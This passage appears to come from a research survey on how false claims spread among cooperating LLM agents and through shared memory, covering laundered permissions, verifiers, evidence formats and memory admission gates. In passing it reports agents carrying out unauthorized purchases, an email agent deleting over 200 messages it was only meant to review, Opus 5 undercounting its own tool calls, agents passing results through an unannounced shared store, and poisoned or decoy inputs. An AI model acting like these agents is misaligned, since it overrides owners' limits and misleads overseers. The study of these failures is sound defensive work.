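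In the benchmark EAL-Bench, one model (the writer) reads a company's history of permissions, changes and revocations and keeps a memory of them. A second model (the executor) receives a request and the writer's memory, but not the history. A hidden program determines what the company permitted. This setup represents one agent's memory over time, not a conversation between peers, but the executor depends on the writer much as the payments agent depends on the intake agent.

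In one case, a manager lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, an entry in the purchasing system lists the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The entry only describes the supplier, but the writer adds refreshments to the stored permission. When someone requests $6,000 of refreshments, the executor finds a matching permission and places the order.

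Two things have to go wrong. Let F mean that the memory wrongly shows an unauthorized action as permitted, and G that the executor carries it out. For unauthorized requests,

laundering rate = P(F) × P(G given F)

The researchers tested seven writers and two executors on tasks in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Some writers produced the memory in a single pass from the full history. Others updated it step by step, seeing only their previous memory and the latest messages. The memory was either free text or a set of structured records. The table averages the results across the three fields.

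| Memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated step by step | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated step by step | 27.7% | 94.5% |

Step-by-step updating did much more harm than either format, because a writer that no longer sees the original messages carries its earlier mistakes forward. Structured records made this worse. They can mark an action "permitted" when nobody gave permission, and in finance they led the executor to carry out 45.9% of unauthorized requests.

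When the structured memory contained a false permission, the executor acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected the memory and repeated the same requests, the executor carried out 1 of 390, which is strong evidence that the memory caused the violations. The executors had no other evidence about what the company permitted, and the researchers had chosen ones that followed a correct memory perfectly, so the 99% figure doesn't show that executors are unusually prone to accepting false claims.

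Repetition was one cause of false permissions. One set of procurement histories differed only in how often someone restated an old permission after the company had replaced it. Writers created false permissions for 0.5% of unauthorized requests with no restatements, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. A peer that repeats "taxis are approved" after the manager has changed the rule is making the same kind of restatement. In cybersecurity, the more common cause was that the writer failed to save a real change, which left the old permission in force.

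Agents can also produce these misleading statements themselves. In another test, Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history after each request, recording what the executor had decided. The writers then created 171 permission records based only on those lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no relevant content. A payments agent's log entry "paid taxi expense" could similarly become a standing permission to pay for taxis. The added lines interfered with permitted work more than they enabled forbidden work. Legitimate actions fell by 14.3 percentage points relative to the control, while unauthorized actions rose by less than three points.

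Losing a restriction can have the same effect as inventing a permission. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 incident in which software shortened an email agent's context and dropped the owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that it was only supposed to review.

### A notepad that carries messages

Agents can also pass claims to each other through storage that nobody presented as shared, as they did when they used a software store as a message board before the Hugging Face attack. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, reproduced this on a small scale. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store where each could save values under names of its choice. In the prompt, they described the store only as part of the agent's workspace, useful for avoiding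 repeated calculations, and did not mention other agents.

Two of the four agents needed each other's results to finish their tasks. In one run, each had to multiply the digit sums of two numbers but knew only one of the numbers. One agent worked out 34 and the other 39, and each saved its result to the shared store. Both then checked the store again, found the other's result and submitted the correct answer, 1,326. The entries didn't show which agent had written them.

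With GPT-6 Astra, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version of the experiment, which another researcher built independently, they succeeded in 47 of 50. In the control condition, the prompts and tools were the same but each agent had a private store, and success fell to 0 of 50 in both versions. The agents that needed each other's results still saved values in every run, and they used their private stores more often than they had used the shared one.

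The shared store clearly carried the information, but the agents wrote notes just as readily in the control, where no one else could read them. Saving a result is therefore not evidence that an agent meant to send a message.

Whether the agents found each other's notes depended heavily on one ordinary instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers removed it, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's note fell from 50 to 1 in both versions. Each agent had looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, and almost none looked again without the instruction.

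Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely or never exchanged information this way, mostly because they saved few results or none. But when the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, both Sonnet agents got the right answer in 48 of 50 runs, and both Gemini agents did in all 50. So a model that seems not to communicate with copies of itself could still rely on anonymous notes from a different model.

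Even a count of how often agents read each other's entries can overstate cooperation, because some reads are accidental. In an earlier test with different wording, GPT-5 Nano agents read each other's entries in 17 of 50 runs, though none had asked for a list of what was in the store. In 61 of the 76 reads, an agent went back to a name it had used itself, often a generic one like "calc" or "temp", and got a value that another agent had since saved over its own.

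One GPT-6 Astra agent noticed such a mix-up. It had saved 52 as the eighth term of a sequence, and another agent, working on a different sequence, then saved 77 under the same name. When the first agent read the entry back, it judged the value incorrect and submitted 52. It could do this because its task contained everything needed to calculate the term. A payments agent that saved "pending" and later read back "approved" could not check the status by recalculating it.

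## Asking agents to give and check evidence

An evidence requirement is an instruction or message format under which a claim must come with support before other agents rely on it. The simplest version is a line in the prompt, such as telling a payments agent that reads "approved" in a shared store to "verify before you pay". This works only if the agent complies, whereas an enforced gate blocks the payment in software even if the agent ignores the instruction.

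*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements for sharing information between agents: the message format must preserve what the receiver needs, the sender must pick out the relevant evidence, and the receiver must use it correctly. Requiring evidence mostly helps with the first two, but several experiments suggest that the third is at least as big a problem.

### A citation, a quoted result and a fresh check

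Suppose the payments agent asks the intake agent to back up the statement "It is approved". The intake agent could give a citation, such as the entry number in the approvals database, or quote a tool result by pasting the line it says the database returned. Or the payments agent could make a fresh check by looking up the entry itself.

A citation needs to be checked before it counts as evidence, because the cited entry may not exist or may concern something else. Even a real and relevant source can lead to a wrong verdict. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether the scientific literature supports various claims about how proteins interact. When the model read one abstract chosen by an expert, its verdicts matched those derived from expert-maintained databases 60.3% of the time.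 When it read five abstracts from a search, they matched 52.2% of the time, slightly less than the roughly 55% it reached with no abstracts. An agent that searched repeatedly and recorded each fact with its source reached just under 80%.

The model made some of the errors because it treated a lack of support as a refutation and so rejected true claims. These claims came from databases, not from peers, but a payments agent could make the same mistake if the approvals database was slow to update and the agent took a missing entry to mean that the manager had said no.

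When the intake agent quotes a tool result, the payments agent is reading text the intake agent wrote, even though the quotation seems to come straight from the database and so looks stronger than a citation. *PCM* (Proof-Carrying Messages, 2026) points out that LLMs sometimes report tool results that never occurred, so even an honest agent's quotation is weak evidence. A digital signature doesn't solve this, since it proves only who sent the message, not whether its claims are true. PCM instead attaches log records made by someone other than the agent, which the receiver can verify cryptographically. Such a record could show that the lookup took place, though not that the database was right.

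A fresh check avoids relying on the sender's account, but the payments agent needs access to the database, and it has to actually look.

### Telling the receiver to rely on evidence

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of requiring evidence among agents that message each other directly. A clean test would deliver identical messages to agents with identical tools and vary only whether they must have evidence before relying on a claim. It would measure separately what the receiver believes, what it does and what ends up in shared state. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) has part of this design. Some of its experiments hold fixed the claim that the acting agent sees, but their purpose is to separate the effects of communication, authorization and execution.

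*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing belief. It studies a handoff in which one agent drafts an answer and a second agent reads the draft, along with its own evidence, and gives the final answer. The tasks included reading comprehension, questions that combine facts from several passages, and writing database queries. The second agent's evidence was always good enough to work from. The researchers kept that evidence fixed and either hid the draft, showed it or reversed its conclusion.

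They tested five receiving models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. In 2,667 cases the receiver could answer correctly without the draft, but it got 297 of these (11%) wrong after reading it. This error rate was highest, at 32%, when Kimi wrote database queries. In 77 of the 82 errors they audited, the receiver had copied the draft's wrong answer.

Neither an explicit instruction to prioritise the evidence nor relabelling the draft as "unverified tool output" reduced these losses. Gong and colleagues had annotators read 60 step-by-step explanations from two of the stronger models, and the annotators agreed almost perfectly that the receiver had cited the relevant evidence and then followed the draft anyway. An agent told to cite its evidence could therefore cite it correctly and still give the wrong answer.

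Warning the receiver exactly where the draft had gone wrong helped most. A general warning helped less, and a warning that pointed to the wrong place didn't help at all.

These results may understate what an instruction can do. The main receiver was GPT-4o mini, an old model. The receivers also already had the evidence, and the instruction was only about how to weigh it. An instruction to take a concrete step, such as "Look up the approval before you pay", may be easier to follow than "give priority to the evidence", but nobody seems to have compared the two.

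There are examples for actions and shared state, but no equivalent comparison. In a coding task from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a teammate says that the compliance team wants the software to wait no more than two seconds for a charge to go through, but admits that the written policy hasn't arrived. The project's records show that a legitimate charge can take 29.4 seconds. Qwen-3.8-Max called the claim "verbal and secondhand", refused to make the change and asked for the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the limit before its helper had looked at the contrary evidence, and damaged the code. Grok-4.5 wrote that "Compliance is clear" and started the edit but never finished it, so the code wasn't damaged.

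In one run, Grok accepted the claim and acted on it, but the shared code ended up intact, so the three outcomes need to be measured separately. About 46% of the runs that used this kind of appeal to authority took a damaging path.

Some agents also check evidence without being told to. In Zhang's unscripted teams, for example, agents opened the code that another agent had cited. Prompting such agents to verify evidence would add little.

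### Fields for source and confidence

Developers can also build the requirement into the message format. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way for different people's agents to communicate in which every claim carries four fields: its source, whether anyone has verified it, how confident the sender is, and how the receiver should handle it. If the intake agent had filled these in honestly when it saved "Taxi, $100, approved", it would have recorded that the approval was a guess based on a form marked "submitted".

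Liu tested the fields on Claude Opus 5 with 53 factual questions, presenting a wrong answer as another agent's conclusion. The wrong answers were near misses, such as a publication date instead of the date of an event. The fields marked the claim as unverified and as coming from an outside agent that had offered no evidence, and included an instruction to treat it as a hypothesis to test. The model could search the web, open pages and run code in some trials, but could only search in others. Each condition had about 212 trials.

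| What the model received | Full tools: adopted the wrong claim | Search only: adopted the wrong claim | Search only: answered correctly | Search only: average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 0% | 0% | 32.5% | 45.5 |
| Wrong claim without fields | 4.2% | 54.2% | 34.0% | 69.2 |
| Wrong claim with fields | 1.4% | 49.5% | 33.5% | 63.6 |
| Wrong claim after recording its own answer | 1.4% | 31.6% | 37.8% | 63.4 |

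Being able to check the claim reduced adoption far more than the fields did. Full tools cut adoption of the unlabelled claim from 54.2% to 4.2%. With search only, the fields lowered adoption by less than five points. Liu had planned two analyses of this difference. The one covering all 53 questions found a significant effect. The other excluded questions that the model always got wrong on its own, and it was inconclusive. With full tools, the fields reduced adoption from nine trials to three, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

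When the model could only use search, the wrong claim made it much more confident but barely changed its accuracy, because it was usually wrong even without the claim. A correct claim raised accuracy to 99.5% under the same restriction, so the model accepted both correct and wrong claims when it had no good way to test them.

In Liu's search-only trials, adoption of the wrong claim fell to 31.6% when the model recorded its own answer before seeing the claim. Gong and colleagues also tried this order and found that it didn't help the receiver stick to its evidence when the draft was wrong. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Gong and colleagues' main measure counts correct answers that the receiver abandoned. Liu's model switched to the wrong claim in 2 of the 68 cases where its recorded answer was correct and 64 of the 141 where it was wrong, so most of the remaining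 adoption replaced one wrong answer with another.

Liu describes all these results as exploratory. The model exceeded its limit on tool calls in 15.5% of trials, which failed a check Liu had registered in advance. The experiment used one model, and the prompts differed in length as well as content. Liu also chose questions that the model couldn't answer from memory and whose answers didn't appear in the first page of search results, so a wrong claim would probably do less harm in ordinary work. The trials measured only answers, so they don't show whether the fields would change what an agent does or saves.

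Agents' accounts of their own work can also be unreliable, which is a problem if they fill in their own "verified" field. The tool logs show that in 30% of trials, Opus 5 misreported how many tool calls it had made. Every error was an undercount, so it wasn't inventing checks.

### Forwarding evidence without the conclusion

A system can leave out the intake agent's conclusion instead of labeling it. The payments agent would then receive the expense form's status field, which is set to "submitted", and would never see the word "approved".

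Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested this approach mainly on hidden-profile tasks, which Anthropic also used to study groups with one well-informed member. In an illustrative case, a team of agents must diagnose a patient with chest pain. All of them read a chart that suggests a heart attack, but three each have one further result, and together those results point to a tear in the aorta.

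An ordinary program, called a router, sits between the agents. When an agent's message restates a sentence from its evidence, the router sends the original sentence to every agent that lacks it and discards the rest of the message. If Cⱼ is the set of evidence sentences that agent j has restated so far, and Fᵢ is the evidence that agent i already holds, then

inbox of agent i = (⋃ Cⱼ) \ Fᵢ

or everything the other agents have restated, minus what agent i already has. The router spots a restatement by looking for the sentence's rare words. Because software does the forwarding, senders don't have to remember to leave out their conclusions. They do have to mention their evidence, though, and nothing makes the receivers use it well.

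With two small models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, this raised accuracy by 39 to 77 percentage points over ordinary messages, depending on the model and the type of task. Two commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, gained about 60 points on the hidden-profile tasks. These gains are so large partly because the researchers designed the tasks so that the shared evidence misleads the group or leaves the question open, and private evidence settles it.

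Some of the improvement came from removing repetition. In groups of 64 Qwen agents, each shared sentence would otherwise have appeared about 41 times per inbox. To isolate the effect of the conclusions, the researchers kept the router but restored the senders' reasoning and answers alongside the evidence. In groups of 16, this lowered accuracy from 88% to 44% for Qwen and from 88% to 54% for Olmo.

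The wording of the evidence mattered less than who had written it. Forwarding the sender's own version of each sentence lowered scores by 35 to 51 points, but a neutral paraphrase by another model lowered them by at most two. Most of the senders' versions came from agents that were arguing for a wrong answer, and many also repeated misleading evidence that the receiver already had. Siboni and colleagues' result therefore fits well with Gong and colleagues' finding that a receiver with good evidence can still copy another agent's bad conclusion.

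But correct conclusions are useful. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing a correct draft lowered the receiver's accuracy by 21 to 25 points, even though the receiver had good evidence of its own. Siboni and colleagues also note that coding and planning may require agents to share intermediate results that don't appear in any original document, but they didn't test such tasks.

The router has no way to check whether evidence is true. When the researchers planted a false sentence, accuracy fell. The router also can't withdraw a sentence after someone corrects it. If the expense form were marked "approved" by mistake, the router would pass the mistake on. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that honest agents can keep relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it has left, and recommends that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition.

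### A separate agent that tries to disprove the claim

A developer can have another agent doubt a claim. Liu recommends telling this verifier to disprove the claim, since a verifier trying to confirm it is more likely to accept it. Liu bases this on running a multi-agent system. Liu reports that a verifier told to disprove a set of search results noticed a code repository whose popularity had risen suspiciously fast, and found decoy repositories whose descriptions were really commands to download them. A review aimed at confirmation had accepted the same results.

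This is one anecdote from the system's author, and it doesn't include how much the verifier missed or how much good data it rejected. False alarms are plausible, because the model that Ai and colleagues tested tended to reject claims when it found no clear support, even though nobody had told it to disprove them.

What the verifier gets to see may matter more than its instructions. Gong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to flag drafts that were probably wrong, then tried several repairs on the flagged cases. For database queries, they got these results:

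| What happened to flagged cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| A model generated and answered checking questions, or an LLM judge repaired the answer | 40.7% with either method |
| The same receiver answered again without the draft | 46.0% |
| A different model answered without the draft | 49.3% |

The most effective "verifiers" were models that redid the task without seeing the claim. Using a different model helped more, though not necessarily because it brought a fresh perspective. Across eight replacement models, the replacement's own ability explained most of how much it helped.

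A verifier also needs first-hand evidence. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, adding observers who had no first-hand evidence made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but it didn't lead the group to the right one. The agents mostly ended up uncertain. Similarly, a verifier without access to the approvals database can cast doubt on "It is approved", but it can't establish whether the manager approved the taxi.

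### When a check is worth its cost

A verifier that makes mistakes can cost more than it saves. Suppose 5% of the approvals that the intake agent reports are false, and the company loses $100 whenever it pays one. A verifier catches 80% of the false approvals. It also wrongly refuses 10% of the true ones, and each wrong refusal costs $10 in delays and staff time. For the average claim,

money saved = 0.05 × 0.80 × $100 = $4.00

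money lost = 0.95 × 0.10 × $10 = $0.95

so the check pays for itself if it costs less than $3.05. In general, if f is the share of false claims, d the share of those that the verifier catches, L the loss from accepting one, r the share of true claims it wrongly refuses and W the cost of a wrong refusal, a check is worthwhile when

cost of checking < f × d × L − (1 − f) × r × W

About 70% of this verifier's refusals would be mistakes, because true claims far outnumber false ones. Checking still saves money, since approving a false claim costs ten times as much as refusing a true one. But that depends heavily on how common false claims are. If only 1% were false, the verifier would save $0.80 per claim by catching false ones and lose $0.99 by refusing true ones, so the company would be better off without it even if it were free.

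Gong and colleagues found the same problem with drafts. In their tests, losing a correct answer was as bad as keeping a wrong one, so a detector had to be much more precise to be useful. For database queries, where 61% of the drafts were wrong, removing flagged drafts improved accuracy only if at least 66% of the flags were correct. For a set of questions where 13% of the drafts were wrong, the threshold was 94%. Gemini's flags were correct 92% of the time on the queries but only 35% on the questions. So removing the flagged drafts raised accuracy on the queries from 40.0% to 46.0% and lowered it on the questions from 74.2% to 73.0%.

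### Several checkers with the same blind spot

Adding verifiers helps less when they tend to miss the same false claims, as verifiers that run on the same model or read the same faulty record do. If each of three verifiers misses 20% of false claims, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8%. Suppose instead that 10% of false claims get past every verifier, and each verifier independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but all three now miss about 10%, and adding more verifiers can't bring that below 10%.

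Adding verifiers also increases wrong refusals. If any of the three can block a payment, and their mistakes on true claims are independent, they will refuse 27% of true claims, compared with 10% for one verifier. In the expense example, those refusals would cost $2.57 per claim. Even with no shared blind spot, and before the company pays for the two extra checks, the three verifiers would save a net $2.39, compared with $3.05 for one.

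*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) works through a similar problem with nine workers that vote yes or no. The votes are synthetic, and no language model took part. Normally each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. But in 10% of cases, a bad source misleads the whole team, and each worker is wrong 80% of the time. The majority is wrong in 11.57% of all cases, compared with 1.96% if the bad source never appears.

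In this model, each worker is wrong 26% of the time on average. At that error rate, the majority would be wrong 5.7% of the time with nine independent workers and 11.4% of the time with five. The model's nine workers, which sometimes share a bad source, are therefore about as reliable as five independent ones.

A verifier can also fail in the same cases as the workers. If it is wrong 2% of the time in normal cases but always wrong when the bad source misleads the workers, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than not checking.

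An LLM that combines several agents' reports may not discount repeated reports enough. Siboni and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues, who found that, unless prompted otherwise, models give a restated copy a fraction of the weight of a new observation, although a copy should get no weight.

### Which claims to check

If a company can check only some of its agents' claims, it seems sensible to check those on which the agents disagree. Krishnamaneni and Kurni compared checking close votes, meaning those split 5–4 or 6–3, with checking cases at random. In the cases checked, the verifier's verdict replaced the majority's. The verifier was wrong 2% of the time, whether or not the agents had a bad source.

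| How often the bad source misleads each worker | Cases checked | Error with no checks | Error after checking close votes | Error after random checks | Error after checking where the expected benefit is greatest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

In the first row, close votes are the best ones to check. Let q be the share of cases with a bad source, p a worker's normal error rate and m the margin of the vote (1 for a 5–4 split, 9 for a unanimous vote). The chance that the majority is wrong is

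q + (1 − 2q) / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵐ)

With q = 0.1 and p = 0.2, this gives 26% for a 5–4 vote, 11% for a 6–3 vote and 10% for a unanimous one. (The formula applies only when a bad source makes workers wrong exactly as often as they are normally right.)

The ranking of the checking policies reverses when the source is slightly more misleading. When it fools each worker 90% of the time, it often fools all nine, and 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. A company that checks only close votes misses all of these errors. Checking at random does better because it catches some of them, and checking unanimous votes first works best.

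To use the best policy, the company would need to know how often its agents share a bad source and how badly that source misleads them. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating error rates from a sample of cases with trusted answers, including both close and lopsided votes. For expenses, someone could ask the manager about a few dozen past payments, including some that every agent said were approved.

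## Checks on what enters shared memory

A verifier that catches a false approval may protect only the agent that asked for the check, not the others that read the same claim in shared memory. A company can therefore check claims before storing them. Admission is the decision to let a claim into shared memory, and an admission gate is the software that makes this decision. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes admission as a collective rule about who may turn candidate information into common memory, and on what evidence.

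### What a gate can decide

The gate receives a claim and its evidence, such as the documents that the agent cites, and returns one of four decisions.

| Decision | What happens to "Taxi, $100, approved" |
|---|---|
| Promote | The claim enters the store, where any agent can retrieve it |
| Request evidence | The claim waits for something better than a form marked "submitted" |
| Keep private | The claim stays out of the store, though the intake agent may keep its own note |
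| Abstain | The gate leaves the question open, perhaps because two records disagree |

Only promotion changes what other agents can read.

The simplest rule admits a claim if more sources support it than contradict it. A stricter rule first merges sources that seem to be copies, then requires at least two independent ones. A source-type rule depends on where the claim came from, not how many sources support it, so it might admit a claim from an official register but not one from a web page. A consistency check compares the claim with its cited sources and with related beliefs in the store. The gate can also pass all this material to an LLM, which decides whether to admit the claim.

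Some designs leave final approval to a person. In *PerMIT* (2026), a model may nominate a memory for sharing, but only the memory's owner can confirm it.

### Three reports, or one report and two copies

Votes can mislead a gate when agents repeat each other. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone reports it, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each report favours truth by 4 to 1, meaning that it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. With k independent reports,

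odds after = (1/4) × 4ᵏ

Three independent reports raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, k is 1 and the odds are even, a probability of 50%. A gate that counts the copies as independent will still calculate 94%.

To find k, the gate has to trace where the claim came from. Agents can declare what they relied on, but they may forget. The gate can also check for similar wording, but an agent can paraphrase. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents DEPEN, a method developed for databases that infers copying from patterns of agreement between sources and gives suspected copiers less weight. The method needs many sources, and two accurate sources will also often agree without copying.

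Software can instead record where claims come from as they pass between agents. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attaches a source, evidence and history to each claim, which reduced unsupported additions in chains of five stages. It doesn't verify or block claims, so a separate check would have to use the record to decide what enters memory. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) applies the same idea when an agent reads from memory, weighting the underlying sources so that none gains influence by having more copies in the store.

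### A team, a store and a reader

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared these rules. In the live part of its Correlated Promotion Benchmark, six agents share a store for six rounds. Each round, they read any documents assigned to them and the beliefs already in the store, then propose claims. The gate determines which claims enter the store, and every agent can retrieve those claims from the next round on. At the end, a separate reader answers a question using only the store.

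In one scenario, one agent reads in a web text that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its new head, while a second agent reads in another web text that the board chose Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a document from an official register confirms Kyle. Some other scenarios start with a single source, which another agent's source sometimes corroborates. Others combine a background fact with a later one that depends on it. In the remaining type, one agent receives two sources at once, and the second is either a copy of the first or an independent restatement.

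The researchers wrote all the scenarios, so they knew which claims were true and which sources were copies. The gate was not given that information. It received the claim, the text and type of the claim's cited sources, the beliefs in the store and any reliance on stored beliefs that the agent had declared.

They ran 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each run, one model played all six agents, the reader and, if the rule required one, the judge. The table gives the range across the four models.

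| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims lost | Reader gave the false answer | Reader gave the true answer, where there was one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 0% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 4–90% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| LLM judge | 32–100% | 0–68% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Two independent sources | 12–31% | 87–95% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source type | 12–16% | 52–87% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

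The columns for claims count every repetition separately, which makes some rules look better or worse than they were. When the gate admitted everything, the Llama agents proposed 735 false claims, compared with 56 to 81 for the other models. Under majority vote, the gate rejected 89% of the Llama agents' false claims, but the reader still gave the false answer in 45% of configurations because one admitted copy was enough. Similarly, a rule can reject many repetitions of a true claim and still let the fact into the store.

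Majority vote did little to protect the reader with any model. In this benchmark, the vote admitted a claim with one supporting source if nothing visible contradicted it, and agents mostly cited sources that agreed with them.

The judges varied more. Qwen admitted everything and Gemma nearly everything. Llama admitted 32% of both the false and the true claims, and Claude admitted 47% of the false ones and 44% of the true ones, so by this measure neither distinguished true claims from false ones. With the Llama judge, its reader still gave the false answer less often, in 22% of configurations instead of 47%, and the true answer slightly more often. With the Claude judge, false answers fell from 44% to 19%, but true answers also fell, from 73% to 40%.

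Requiring two independent sources kept out most false claims but an even larger share of true ones. In the 60 configurations that didn't give one agent two sources at once, it admitted nothing. Some of those scenarios contained independent corroboration, but a different agent held it, and the rule counted only the sources that each claim cited. DEPEN and a rule from GovMem, a system for reviewing correlated claims, made the same decisions as this rule on three of the models and similar ones on Claude.

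The source-type rule did best overall, with false answers in 6% to 9% of configurations. Li and colleagues report 22% to 47% for the other rules that still let the reader answer, although their own results for the Claude judge show 19%. The scenarios also suited the source-type rule. Its readers gave the true answer 90% of the time in scenarios with a conflict or a single source, where the rule could rely on an authoritative document. In scenarios that combined a background fact with a later one, the rule admitted nothing and its readers were never right.

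### Two existing memory systems

The researchers also tested parts of two published systems. One was Mem0, a memory store that extracts facts from a conversation and then decides whether to add, update or delete an entry or make no change (*Choosing How to Remember*, 2026). When the gate in front of it admitted everything, Mem0 merged 86% of the admitted claims from Llama agents into existing memories, but the reader still gave the false answer in 41% of configurations. Most of these merges combined a false claim with a memory that already held the same false belief. When the gate used the source-type rule, Mem0 did about as well as the benchmark's own store.

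A-MemGuard is a defence against poisoned memories. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), it normally compares the reasoning that different memories lead to and filters out memories whose reasoning deviates from the consensus. In the benchmark, its consistency checker checked each claim alongside the claim's cited sources and the five most similar beliefs in the store. It rejected 18% of the false claims from Llama agents and at most 1% of those from the other models. With Claude, it kept about half of all claims private, including a third of the true ones, but let every false one through.

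These false claims came with sources that supported them, so checking a claim against its source could not expose the error. The test doesn't show how well A-MemGuard works against the planted memories it was designed to catch.

A gate trained on examples might do better than any of the hand-written rules. The benchmark's static part has 400 test cases, which the researchers built from public fact-checking and citation data and labeled in advance with the correct decision. Two simple trained classifiers were correct about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule. However, the correct decision depended on the researchers' own requirement of two independent sources, and nobody has tried the classifiers with a running team of agents.

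### Rewording a claim or changing its label

The source-type rule's low rate of false answers depends on correct labels. The researchers gave one agent a false source and a copy of it that differed only in wording and label. The table shows how often the reader then gave the false answer.

| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy, labelled as web text | Reworded copy, labelled as an official register |
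|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| LLM judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Two independent sources | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Source type | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The rule requiring two independent sources worked only against exact copies, because it detected copies by similar wording. The source-type rule, which did not check for copies, ignored the reworded text as long as it came from the web, but usually admitted it once it was labelled "register".

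A company using this rule would need to control who assigns the labels. If the intake agent can label its own note as a manager's decision, the gate gives no protection against that agent's mistakes. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) instead bases a claim's authority on the software's record of the channel it arrived through and on what the principal said. It ranks stored claims by how strongly they bind the agent, from descriptions up to permissions, and limits each one to the uses its source supports. "It is approved" from the intake agent could then stay in memory as a description without becoming permission to pay. But a correctly labeled claim can still be wrong, since even a real register can contain errors.

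### Why perfect copy detection isn't enough

To find out how much of the problem came from missed copies, Li and colleagues gave the independent-source rule the true lineage, which no real gate would have. In tests on Qwen and Claude, this version rejected every exact or reworded copy, whatever its label, and the reader never gave a false answer in those cases. But it admitted false claims supported by two independent sources in 95% of configurations, and true claims with the same support in 90%.

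Lineage can show how many separate sources a claim has, but not whether they are right. In the earlier calculation, two independent reports raise the probability to 80%, so a gate that admits every such claim will still be wrong one time in five. Correct lineage also doesn't help with a true claim that has only one source, and the rule rejected every true claim whose second source was a copy.

Agents can also share an error without copying each other's conclusions. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted rumours more than 50% of the time under both majority voting and review by a judge, even though the judge could read the original material. Agents can give different explanations that all depend on the same unsupported connection between facts. To catch this, a gate would need to identify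 the connections the agents added themselves.

### What the reader does with a false belief

When the store held exactly one false belief and no true one, the reader repeated the false belief in 97% to 99% of cases for each of the four models. There were 553 such cases in total.

The reader's instructions help explain this figure. They described the store's contents as "vetted beliefs" and told the reader to use nothing else, so a reader that repeated a false belief was following its instructions. A payments agent that could open the approvals database could discover the mistake. The result therefore shows what can happen when an agent depends completely on shared memory, but it doesn't measure how often agents believe false memories when they can check them. The scenarios were also all fictional, which kept the models from answering from their own knowledge, but the result doesn't show how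 often such errors occur in a real company.

Having a true belief in the store gave the reader substantial protection against a false one. When the store held one false belief and at least one true belief, the reader gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases. It gave both answers in another 46 cases. If those are included, the false answer appeared in 60% of cases for Qwen, 43% for Gemma, 33% for Llama and 16% for Claude. The protection weakened as false beliefs accumulated. With three or more false beliefs beside a true one, the reader gave only the false answer in 42% of cases, though there were only 24 such cases.

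All these cases came from the scenarios with conflicting sources, where an official document later settled the question. A true belief without that confirmation might have helped less. Still, the result suggests that strict gates have a drawback the table of admission rates doesn't show, since a rejected true claim might have corrected a false one that was admitted.

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) also found that a second source helps. Across five models, remarks often lost their hedging when they were saved, and agents followed memories that sounded confident regardless of where they came from. The paper concludes that no single memory should be enough to decide an important action, and that the store should keep any doubt expressed in the original remark.

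### Turning off the agents' access to memory

Agents might read a false claim in the store and propose it again, making it look better supported. Li and colleagues tested how much this mattered by stopping the agents from reading the store while still letting the reader access it. They used the rule that admitted everything and ran 60 configurations with Qwen and 60 with Claude.

The Claude agents proposed an average of 2.2 claims per configuration instead of 8.3. But the number of false claims admitted fell only from 28 to 27, and the reader gave the false answer in 23% of configurations instead of 27%. Qwen's agents had proposed few claims to begin with. The gate admitted 33 of their false claims with or without access, and the reader's false answers fell from 30% to 25%.

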